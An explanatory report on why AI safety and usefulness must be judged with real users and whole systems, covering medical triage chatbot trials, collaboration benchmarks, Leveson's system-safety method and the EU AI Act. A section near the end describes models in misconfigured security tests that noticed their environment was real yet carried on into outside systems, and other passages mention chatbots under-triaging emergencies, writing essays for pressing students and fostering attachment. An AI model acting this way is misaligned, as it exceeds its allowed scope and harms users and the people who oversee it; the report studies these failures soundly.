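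A study of 160 outpatients with low back pain suggests that better questions could reduce the first loss. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* tested two newer models on triage, or judging how urgently a patient needs care. Given only the patient's main complaint, DeepSeek was right in 84.4% of cases and ChatGPT in 75.6%. When the models also had answers to a structured questionnaire, accuracy rose to 90.6% for DeepSeek and 93.1% for ChatGPT. However, the researchers took this information from medical records, so the patients didn't have to decide what to tell the models or how to interpret the replies.

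A trial in China tested people using a newer model, but no results seem to have appeared. According to the registry record for NCT07250516, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, the trial aimed to recruit 6,360 participants and finished in July 2025. Each participant read one of 48 short cases, so this trial did not involve real patients either. Participants guessed the diagnosis and the urgency, then used either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. The researchers also tested four AI models alone and 33 physicians on the same cases.

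The Oxford trial didn't record people's guesses before they used a chatbot. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a paper on chatbots that ask for context, cites an earlier study in which few people changed their diagnosis or decision after searching the internet. If that was also true in the Oxford trial, much of the control group's success came from what they already knew, and the chatbots may have led some people away from a right answer.

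One exclusion rule in the Chinese trial could make DeepSeek's results look better than they should. The researchers excluded people who finished in under three minutes with the search engine, or in under six minutes with DeepSeek. If people who rush are worse at diagnosis, the stricter limit would remove more of them from the DeepSeek group.

Lahore University of Management Sciences is sponsoring a trial of a possible remedy. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* lists the trial as still recruiting. It will compare a standard chatbot with a new interface meant to address both problems found in Oxford, where people left out symptoms and misread the advice.

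### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions, which gave 960 replies. Three physicians independently set the correct urgency, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. In 51.6% of emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, an error called under-triage.

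ChatGPT Health's advice tended to be less urgent when patients, or their family or friends, played down the symptoms. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that it was less likely to refer suicidal users to a crisis line when they described a specific plan, even though a specific plan is usually a reason for more concern.

Two months later, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, argued that the test had been too much like an exam. Its instructions made the chatbot choose A, B, C or D, use only the information in the message, and answer without asking questions first. The researchers gave 17 scenarios to five other models, first with similar instructions and then as messages a patient might type. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1%.

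The format made a much larger difference in one case of severe asthma, which the researchers ran 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 runs when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

These results show that the format of a test can create apparent failures, but they don't support the title's claim that capability isn't the problem. Models still chose the wrong level of urgency about 30% of the time when given the patient-style messages. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used Ramaswamy's original prompts, GPT-5.2 recognised the emergency in all 16 versions of both an asthma case and a diabetic one, while Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it in only 7 of the asthma versions and 9 of the diabetic ones. Removing the exam instructions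 from those prompts improved some models' answers and worsened others'.

No patients took part in the reply's experiments. Language models wrote the scenarios and the patient-style messages, and each model got one message with no chance to follow it up. Two of the five models tested also sorted the free-text answers by level of urgency. The researchers couldn't use ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia. They acknowledge these limitations and say they are not claiming that chatbots do better with real consumers than in written cases.

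Making someone choose between A, B, C and D also resembles the decision users face. A chatbot may mention both rest and the emergency department, but the parent still has to go to the hospital or stay at home. In the reply's experiments, AI judges turned each answer into a decision, whereas Oxford's participants had to do that themselves and often did it badly. The 51.6% figure therefore shouldn't be read as the share of real emergencies in which ChatGPT Health would misdirect people, but the reply doesn't provide a better estimate.

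### Three tiers of evaluation

Few developers could run a trial like Oxford's for every version of a model. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose three tiers of evaluation:

1. Tests of the model alone, as a quick and cheap screen for basic ability.
2. Tests with substitutes for people, such as simulated users, while developers are trying out designs.
3. Tests with real participants, for systems that are close to release.

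They also want testers to measure more than accuracy, and they sort the measures into three groups. Team performance includes the quality of the result and the time it took. Outcomes for the person include learning, mental effort and whether they rely on the AI only when they should. Collaborative fluency covers how well the person and the AI understand each other and recover from mistakes. For the parent with the feverish child, doing well on these measures might mean making the right decision about the hospital, knowing more about fevers next time, and finding out quickly that the chatbot had misunderstood a symptom.

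Their suggested first benchmark uses real bugs in open-source software. Programmers would fix some alone and others with AI, either working together in real time or taking turns, and the AI would also try by itself. Testers would count the bugs fixed, check whether the programmers were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions, and test the programmers' unaided skill before and after. The skill tests would reveal a harm like the one in the Turkish classrooms.

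The obvious objection to testing with users is cost, since researchers have to recruit people, get ethical approval and wait for results. Kulveit and colleagues reply that shared platforms could spread the expense, and that medicine already has a market for finding trial participants quickly. Payments to participants in the Oxford trial came to about £2,900, which suggests that they need not be the main obstacle. Delay is a stronger objection. Collecting the data took less than eight weeks, but the paper came out 16 months after the last conversation, and by then developers had released newer models.

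Another objection to testing with users is that people differ in skill and motivation, so the results are noisy and hard to reproduce. Larger samples help, and so does testing the same person with and without AI. Kulveit and colleagues think skill at using AI is especially important to measure. Some of the variation can also reveal faults that an average score would hide, such as a chatbot working only for people who describe their symptoms clearly.

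The second tier, testing with simulated users, is the weakest part of the plan. Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulated users probably lack much of the bias, tiredness and emotion of real ones, and recommend them only for early screening. But the Oxford results suggest that even screening could mislead, because the simulated patients did little to predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. Before relying on simulated users, a developer should check that they fail in the same scenarios as real ones.

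### Simulated users and scripted teammates

Researchers are building such tests anyway. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used simulated teenagers and adults to test how ten models treat people. In 48,540 six-turn conversations, another model judged whether the chatbot had shown a helpful behaviour or avoided a harmful one, drawing on 809 criteria. On average, the models showed the helpful behaviours 68.7% of the time but avoided the harmful ones only 53.1% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student under deadline pressure kept asking for help, and Claude Sonnet 5 eventually supplied a whole essay, "ready to paste in".

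ImpactBench can show that a model writes essays for students who press it to, but not what those students fail to learn as a result. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that it measures "behavioral proxies for human impact", and that a model passing a test of support for independence doesn't show that any user becomes more independent. Its six-turn conversations are also too short to reveal dependence or fading skills, which develop over months. Because the scenarios are deliberately difficult, the failure rates don't show how often these failures happen in ordinary use. The team wants others to combine its simulations with evidence from real users.

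Tests can also use conflicting criteria. ImpactBench's health tests count a model's offering a diagnosis as a fault, whereas the Oxford trial counted it as a success when a user came away with a relevant one. Training a chatbot to do well on the first might make it do worse on the second.

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) simulates physical tasks instead of conversations. In a virtual building, an AI assistant sees what a simulated person, controlled by a second AI model, sees and tells that person what to do, for example while clearing up broken glass in a laboratory. Software then checks whether everything is in the right place. The best of 12 assistants, Claude Fable 5.1, completed 41.7% of the 120 tasks. It completed 85% of those that mostly needed a single decision, but only 20% of those that needed step-by-step guidance.

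Wang and colleagues instructed the simulated person to follow the assistant and not its own intentions, which makes it unusually obedient. Participants in the Oxford study often ignored good advice, so scores with real people could well be lower. Scores also changed when a different model played the person, although the ranking of the assistants stayed fairly stable. All four assistants in this comparison did best when Gemini 3.1 Pro played the person. The researchers suggest that this makes Gemini a good stand-in for a human, but the scores don't show that, because the model that is easiest to guide may not be the most lifelike. They leave the comparison with real users to future work.

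A third approach tests whether a model is a good teammate. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models through 240 tasks. Each model first worked alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing went wrong, and finally with a teammate who caused a problem. A model's score included only tasks it could solve alone, so a low score reflects poor teamwork rather than a lack of knowledge. The best score was 82.2 out of 100, and models with nearly the same general ability differed by up to 11 points.

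In one group of tasks, a teammate knows the fact that decides the answer but doesn't realise that it matters, much like the parent who leaves out a symptom. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests, while models that anyone can download passed only 30%. This gives some reason to hope that the best current models would draw more information out of users than the models in the Oxford trial did. But the leading models passed only 45% of the tests in which a teammate became upset and stopped contributing.

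No people took part in these tests. The difficult teammate followed a fixed script, and other AI models filled the other roles. The scores measure whether a model asks for missing information, but not whether a frightened parent would understand the question. Someone who holds the property view could welcome this benchmark because it measures teamwork as an ability of the model, without any users.

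Tests with live people can also follow a standard format. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had people solve a puzzle with GPT-4.1 through conversation to study common ground, the knowledge that two partners share and know they share. Some patterns matched those in earlier research on pairs of people, but others clearly differed. A benchmark like this is slower than one without live people, but researchers don't have to guess how a person would respond.

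### What model-only tests are still good for

A model-only test can still rule a chatbot out, so these results don't require Guest's complete rejection of benchmarks. If a model can't recognise an emergency given the full scenario, a parent who describes half the symptoms is unlikely to get better advice from it.

Testing a model alone also helps to find the cause of a failure. Without the models' score of 94.9% when tested alone, Bean and colleagues could not have known whether users failed because the models lacked medical knowledge or because that knowledge didn't reach the users. A developer would need more medical training data to fix the first problem, and a model that asks better questions and gives clearer advice to fix the second.

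Some faults are easier to find without people. A tester can send a model the same question hundreds of times, changing one word at a time, which would be a good way to look for contradictory advice like that on the brain haemorrhage. A person given the same scenario 25 times wouldn't react afresh each time. Other tests would be unethical with real users, such as watching whether a chatbot gives a crisis line number to suicidal people who describe their plans. Researchers have to test this with written cases, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did.

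The speed of model-only tests matters most after an update, when a company can repeat one overnight but would need weeks for another trial with users. How far the company can trust the quick test depends on how well it predicted users' results before. The Oxford team checked this with only 236 exam questions and 300 simulated conversations in addition to their trial. A company that already tests its chatbot with real users could therefore do the same at little extra cost.

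## Safety as a property of the whole system or of the model

Developers often judge a model's safety by testing it alone, checking whether it refuses dangerous requests, avoids false statements and follows instructions. Aircraft and power station engineers usually apply the word "safe" to a whole system, including its operators, managers and rules. In this sense, a chatbot could pass all its developer's safety tests and still be part of an unsafe medical service if parents who consult it stay at home when they should go to hospital.

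### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

System safety is a branch of engineering that manages hazards across a whole system, from its design to how people run it. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that accidents come from inadequate control over how people, machines and organisations interact, and that a broken part is only one possible cause.

She therefore separates safety from reliability. A part is reliable if it meets its specification under the conditions its designers assumed, while a system is safe if it causes no accidents. A chemical plant can reliably produce its chemicals while steadily releasing poison into the surrounding area, and a car with working brakes can still hit the car in front if the driver brakes too late.

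Leveson draws on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's analysis of the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The first officer normally stayed to check, but he had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep to the timetable. The captain couldn't see the doors and had no indicator light to show their position. The car deck had no partitions to hold back the water, because drivers needed to get on and off easily.

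The crewman's falling asleep was an ordinary failure that needn't have sunk the ship. A sister ship had once safely made the same crossing with its doors open. The people who designed the ship, planned the timetable and ran the crossing had each made decisions that seemed reasonable to them, without knowing how those decisions would combine.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe an accident in which nothing broke. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had leg sensors to detect touchdown so that software could shut off the engines. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software's requirements didn't include it. The software treated the false signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

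### Leveson's method on a small example

Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). One of her examples is a dangerous power source under a cover. A person opens and closes the cover by hand, and an automatic controller should turn the power off when the cover opens and on again when it closes. The analysis has four main steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The analysts name the losses that people want to prevent, in this case someone's injury or death. They then name the hazards, meaning states of the system that lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. Here, the hazard is a person's exposure to the live power source. Turning the hazard round gives a safety constraint: the power must be off whenever the cover is not fully closed. "Whenever the cover is open" would leave a gap, because the controller may not know where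 the cover is.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each thing and what information comes back. The person moves the cover, a sensor reports its position, and the controller switches the power.
3. List the unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe in four ways, as the table shows.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen, or how a safe command could fail to take effect.

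The third step also works when the controller is a person. The last column of the table applies it to the parent with the feverish child.

| How an action can be unsafe | Controller switching the power | Parent taking the child to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when it should | The power stays on after the cover opens | The parent keeps a seriously ill child at home |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The power comes on while the cover is open | The parent takes a child with a mild cold to a crowded waiting room, where the child catches something worse |
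| It happens at the wrong time | The power goes off too late, or comes on before the cover has fully closed | The parent waits until morning |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable, because each command is a single event | The parent leaves before a doctor has seen the child |

In the fourth step, the analysts might find that the power could stay on because a switch has jammed, which they would also find with an older method that looks for broken parts. They might also find that it could stay on because the sensor reports late, because nobody told the programmers about the requirement, or because the controller's record, which Leveson calls its process model, wrongly shows the cover as closed. A parent's process model is their picture of how ill the child is, and it can still be wrong after a chatbot has given them a sound list of illnesses.

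Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. They developed and promote the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. The method also depends on who does the analysis. Leveson acknowledges that no tool can identify hazards and that a list of hazards contains only what the people involved agree to prevent. If nobody invites parents, the list may leave out a hazard that any parent would have mentioned. Kubes found much the same problem in human-centred design.

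STPA is used to find worst cases rather than likely ones, so it can't by itself show whether a medical chatbot does more good than harm. Leveson discusses this difficulty for medicines, where a doctor takes a risk whether they prescribe a drug or withhold it. Likewise, withdrawing a chatbot would prevent its bad advice, but some parents would then use a search engine or go without advice.

### Why a phishing email looks like any other email

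McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the engineers' approach "downstream" safety, because it assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that means particular roads, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" safety concerns a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a use for it, including whether it can produce harmful content or evade human control.

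An automatic door shows why it is difficult to make a component safe before knowing where it will be used. In a building, the door should open whenever someone asks, in case of fire. On a train, it must stay closed between stations, but passengers must be able to open it in an emergency once the train has stopped. Nobody could tell from the door alone which rules apply. The developer of a general-purpose model is like a door maker who doesn't know whether the door will go into a building or a train.

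The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against upstream safety in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model was never given. To prevent the model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about homework, since a model can't determine whether an essay question comes from a student who should be answering it alone.

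They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a program wrote the message. They also want testers to measure how much a new model adds to what criminals could already do, and to treat attacks on models as early warnings for the people who build defences. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a company that discovers a misuse it can't prevent has to admit that it sells a dangerous product.

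The essay's title is broader than its argument, which is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor consider their case weaker for accidents and bias. They exclude reliance on bad medical advice from it and say that studying models makes sense for that problem. They also allow exceptions within misuse, such as images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

The essay first listed sexual images made without a person's consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person consented. A correction accepts this but adds that refusing to produce any nude images is a reasonable restriction, whereas refusing to write any emails is not. By this reasoning, a developer can often put a safeguard in the model even when the model lacks context, provided the safeguard doesn't also block too many harmless requests.

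*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to the essay, agrees that many safeguards belong in the surrounding system but argues that others belong in the model, and objects to ruling out either in advance. Keeping both options open is a more useful rule for a developer.

AI agents have also changed the phishing example since 2024. An agent that builds the web page, sends the emails and collects the passwords has information about every step of the fraud, so its developer has more reason to expect it to refuse. A criminal could still divide the job among several agents so that each part looks innocent.

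### What a model's scores leave out

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts, appeared in early 2025. In a response titled *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) of Delft University of Technology objects that the report treats safety mostly as a technical problem with technical solutions. The report acknowledges that risk assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. It also describes system safety, but omits this from its executive summary. Dobbe thinks the report's findings should have led to a different approach, because safety can be understood only by considering people and technology together.

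He also calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. This follows if "safe" means safe in any use, since nobody can list the hazards of every possible use. But suppliers of general-purpose products usually make a narrower promise. A cable manufacturer states the maximum current a cable can carry, and electricians stay below it. An AI company could similarly name the uses it has tested and the conditions users must meet.

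In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI with earlier disasters. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on the car industry. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a program tells two kinds of case apart. Kroll and colleagues think good scores on accuracy, fairness or alignment are necessary but cannot establish safety.

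One example is the automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that the system's success on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it on the MAX, although the MAX version differed in important ways. A company makes a similar argument when it cites a model's exam scores to sell a chatbot to parents, because it too relies on how a component performed in a different setting.

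Another example is a program that chose which patients in the United States should get extra care. It used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but missed this problem. A test of how well the program predicted costs would not have revealed it. Someone could have found it by comparing the predictions with patients' actual health, without observing hospitals at work. So the case partly supports better testing of the model.

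Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the argument against relying on model scores into a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is how the AI behaves in use. M is the model, S is everything developers build around it, such as instructions, memory, tools and an interface, and C is the context, including the users, the task and the people who supervise it. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. The first passes each question straight to the model. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. M is the same in both hospitals, so no test of the model alone could show which one gives safer advice.

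Vishwarupe and colleagues also had trained coders examine 16 benchmarks for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what people intend. None of the benchmarks scored whether an answer helps users check it, for example by stating its assumptions or uncertainty. This is a serious gap for anyone who expects human oversight to catch a model's mistakes.

They then tested three leading models with four sets of instructions and collected 180 conversations. Instructions to help the user check the answer raised one model's score for this to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. They take this as evidence that developers can't close the gap by working on models alone. But the result counts equally against trying to make a system safe without examining the model, because the same instructions worked on one model and not on another.

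### Three layers of testing

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to organise the tests in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). Their first layer, capability, covers what the AI system produces and how its technical parts behave. The second, human interaction, covers what happens when people use it. The third, systemic impact, covers its effects on society, the economy and the environment. For a medical chatbot, testers might ask:

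- at the capability layer, how often its advice is wrong;
- at the human interaction layer, whether parents understand the advice and act on it;
- at the systemic layer, whether emergency departments fill with healthy children, or whether people lose trust in doctors, once millions of parents use it.

Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing safety tests belonged to the first layer. Tests at one layer can't replace tests at another. If emergency departments filled up, for example, nobody could tell from that alone whether the chatbot's advice was too cautious or parents were ignoring it.

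Even the first layer depends on people, because somebody has to decide which outputs are harmful. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites a study of two public datasets that record which AI answers people prefer. The raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and mistakes explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements. Developers who keep only the majority's choice have therefore partly decided whose idea of harm counts.

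An international meeting in Singapore in May 2026 shows how far the system view has spread. More than 100 people from AI companies, universities, governments and civil society agreed on priorities for safety research. They accepted that risk depends on how AI interacts with users, tools and the company that runs it, and made society's resilience to AI failures a main research area. They also want companies to release some products gradually and measure the effects on users' mental health, much as drug companies run clinical trials.

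But the agenda covers only technical research, much of it on how to build, test and monitor the technology. It defines an AI system as one or more models plus parts such as an interface and content filters. Kroll and colleagues include the staff, their incentives and how a customer buys the product. They would therefore count a tired nurse who approves the chatbot's advice as part of the system, while the Singapore definition places her outside it.

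### Harms that build up over weeks

Some harms appear only when people use AI repeatedly. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for reliance that grows faster than the evidence for it, as when the benefits office's caseworkers came to trust the software and caught fewer of its errors. An agent with a memory may also save a misleading statement from one conversation and treat it as an established fact weeks later. A test that starts afresh with every question would miss both problems. The paper offers a framework but no new data, so it doesn't show how common these failures are.

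Emotional reliance is the slow harm that researchers have tested most directly. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a four-week randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a version of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

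People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people. The differences between the randomised groups were less clear. Users of the voice versions at first seemed less lonely and dependent than text users, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

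The trial's most quoted result is the link between heavy use and loneliness. The researchers assigned each person's chatbot version and topics, but participants decided how long to talk, so this result is not randomised. Lonely people may simply have talked more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one.

In a later study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied the model's behaviour more directly, by adjusting how strongly it encouraged a relationship with the user. In trials with about 3,500 people, models that encouraged a relationship were appealing at first. Over a month that appeal declined, but signs of attachment and people's intention to seek AI companionship in future both grew. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to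 their psychological and social health.

This bears on Guest's dilemma, that companion chatbots should do little for users who know they aren't people and will probably harm those who don't. A 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak gives some support to the first part. People felt more "heard" by AI-written replies than by replies from other people, but felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from an AI. However, the experiment tested replies to a message, not months of companionship.

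The dilemma leaves out people who know they are talking to a program and grow attached to it anyway. Participants in Kirk's trials knew they were using AI, and their attachment still grew. If that is common, a label reminding users that the chatbot isn't human will not protect them, and a company would have to change how the chatbot behaves or how long people use it.

A small rate of harm can also affect many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. A trial of 1,000 typical users would include one or two of them, too few to study. This is a good reason to keep monitoring after release, and the evidence may be easy to find. Dai and colleagues (2026) found that discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT nearly six months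 before journalists reported the problem.

Whether this is a failure of the model depends partly on what the developer can change. Kirk's trials showed that a developer can make a model more or less friendly, and that this affects users. But the harm may be that users spend fewer evenings with friends, which would not appear in a transcript of a conversation.

### What a model can do, whoever uses it

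The case for treating safety as a property of the model is strongest when the model alone supplies the dangerous ability. If a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, anyone with access to the model can use that ability. One criminal could then do great damage, even if most users mean well.

A company that runs its own model can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, users can run it without that monitoring. Any remaining protection has to come from the model itself or from defences in the wider world, such as faster repairs to vulnerable software.

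The formula B = f(M, S, C) allows for such dangers. Calling a model safe could mean that it behaves acceptably with every S and C that people might choose, and a single bad combination would prove that wrong. One convincing demonstration can establish that a model is dangerous, because this means only that some realistic combination leads to serious harm. Testing a model can therefore give good evidence of danger, but much weaker evidence of safety. This is also why it is worth knowing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, provided the testers have tried hard enough to find it.

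System safety itself depends on such tests. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies Leveson's method to the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. One of its constraints is that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If they fall behind, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. Enforcing this constraint requires measuring what the model can do.

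Kroll and colleagues reject the whole question of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because they think it distracts from how parts interact in real systems. Their objection is fair when applied to speculation that never mentions a company, a user or a safeguard. But it is still important to ask how a particular model tends to behave, since it can keep the same tendencies when it is used in a different system.

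### A misconfigured test and a reckless model

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about security tests in which its models had entered real systems outside the test. The tests were meant to be simulations, and the models were told they were, but a configuration error had left a connection to the internet. The models saw evidence that their environment was real, but discounted it and carried on. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned.

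Someone who treats safety as a property of the whole system would start with the test environment's connection to the outside. Before each test, a person who did not set up the environment could check that it is sealed. The network could block outside connections unless someone had approved them, and a separate monitor could stop the test if any traffic got out. These measures would have prevented the incidents whatever the models believed, and would work just as well for a more reckless model.

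Someone who treats safety as a property of the model would start with the evidence the model discounted. Anthropic could train its models to stop and ask when what they observe conflicts with what they have been told. This might have kept the mistake harmless, even though it would not have repaired the connection. It would also help where Anthropic doesn't control the configuration, such as when a customer tells an agent that it is working on a practice copy of a database but it is connected to the live one.

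Leveson's method covers both repairs if the analyst treats the AI model as a controller. Its process model was wrong, like that of a power controller that records a cover as closed when it is open. The usual remedy is better feedback, but here the AI model had received the feedback and given it too little weight. An analyst would miss this by looking only at the network or by assuming that the AI model would behave as specified.

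The incidents also show a weakness in tests of behaviour. Developers worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use, but these models treated a real situation as a test. A model that is careful only when it classifies a situation as real could do serious harm if it mistakes real use for a test, so testers need to vary the cues about whether the situation is real, as well as the task.

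Of the two repairs, sealing the test environment is easier to check. An engineer can confirm in an afternoon that the environment has no route to the internet, but nobody can yet confirm that a trained model will take contrary evidence seriously in every situation it might meet. Until someone can, a company should make both repairs, and plan each on the assumption that the other will fail.

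## How law and policy use the two views

Like safety engineers, lawmakers can focus on what a model is able to do or on how people use it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates both. After amendments in 2026, most of its rules about use start later than its rules about models.

### The AI Act from Article 1 to Article 51

Under Article 1, one purpose of the EU AI Act is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. This is an aim, so it doesn't commit the EU to either view of what AI is. Article 3 is closer to the property view. It defines an AI system as "a machine-based system" that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition doesn't require a user, so a model running unattended meets it. Guest's abacus falls outside the definition because it doesn't infer anything.

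Use matters more in the rules for "high-risk" systems, which are the strictest rules short of a ban. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, covers safety components of regulated products and uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment and public benefits. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, this means the use, context and conditions described in the documents of the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The classification therefore depends on the relationship between people and technology that the provider describes, which may differ from the one that develops.

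The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a purpose is high-risk, so a provider can't avoid the rules just by having someone approve each result. A system can be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, spots departures from past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. These exemptions describe how a person and a machine divide the work, much as Guest's rows do. The exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically.

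Deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, have other duties. Under Article 26, they must appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform the people it affects. Article 27 requires some of them, mainly public bodies and private firms that provide public services, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use the system. They must describe how they will use it, which groups of people it may harm, how people will oversee it and how to complain. Two benefits offices with identical software might have to write quite different assessments because these details can differ between them.

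Article 51 returns to the model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × adjustable numbers in the model × pieces of text in the training data

Training a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training a model twice the size on the same text exceeds it. The calculation doesn't depend on who will use either model. Compute is only a rough guide to ability, so a provider may contest the presumption by pointing to what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and its criteria include the number of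 users.

The mixture is reasonable, since some dangers come from the model itself and others from a particular use. But it leaves a gap for people like the parent with the feverish child. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so when the parent uses a chatbot at home, no deployer has to appoint an overseer or assess the risks. If the chatbot's provider also rules out medical use in its documents, the high-risk rules may not apply at all.

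### Which duties apply in December 2026

Companies were due to start following most of the high-risk rules in August 2026. Just before that date, the European Parliament and Council postponed these rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Provision | What it depends on | Closer to | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3, definition of AI | how the machine produces its output | property view | February 2025 |
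| Article 51, systemic risk | training compute or capabilities | property view | August 2025 |
| Article 6, high-risk classes | the use the provider intends | relational account | December 2027 (Annex III uses), August 2028 (regulated products) |
| Article 14, human oversight | what overseers are able to do | relational account | as Article 6 |
| Articles 26 and 27, deployers' duties | the deployer's staff and the people affected | relational account | as Article 6, though Article 27 covers only Annex III uses |

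The postponement fell mostly on rules about people and AI together, but it also covers requirements for the machine alone, such as accuracy. Lawmakers delayed the rules partly because companies had no technical standards to follow, and not out of a preference for the property view. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one standard, on quality management.

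Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes to it are mostly cosmetic. But the delay has real effects on people, because a hiring tool that reaches the market before December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

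The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Employers had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They must now "take measures to support" that understanding, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

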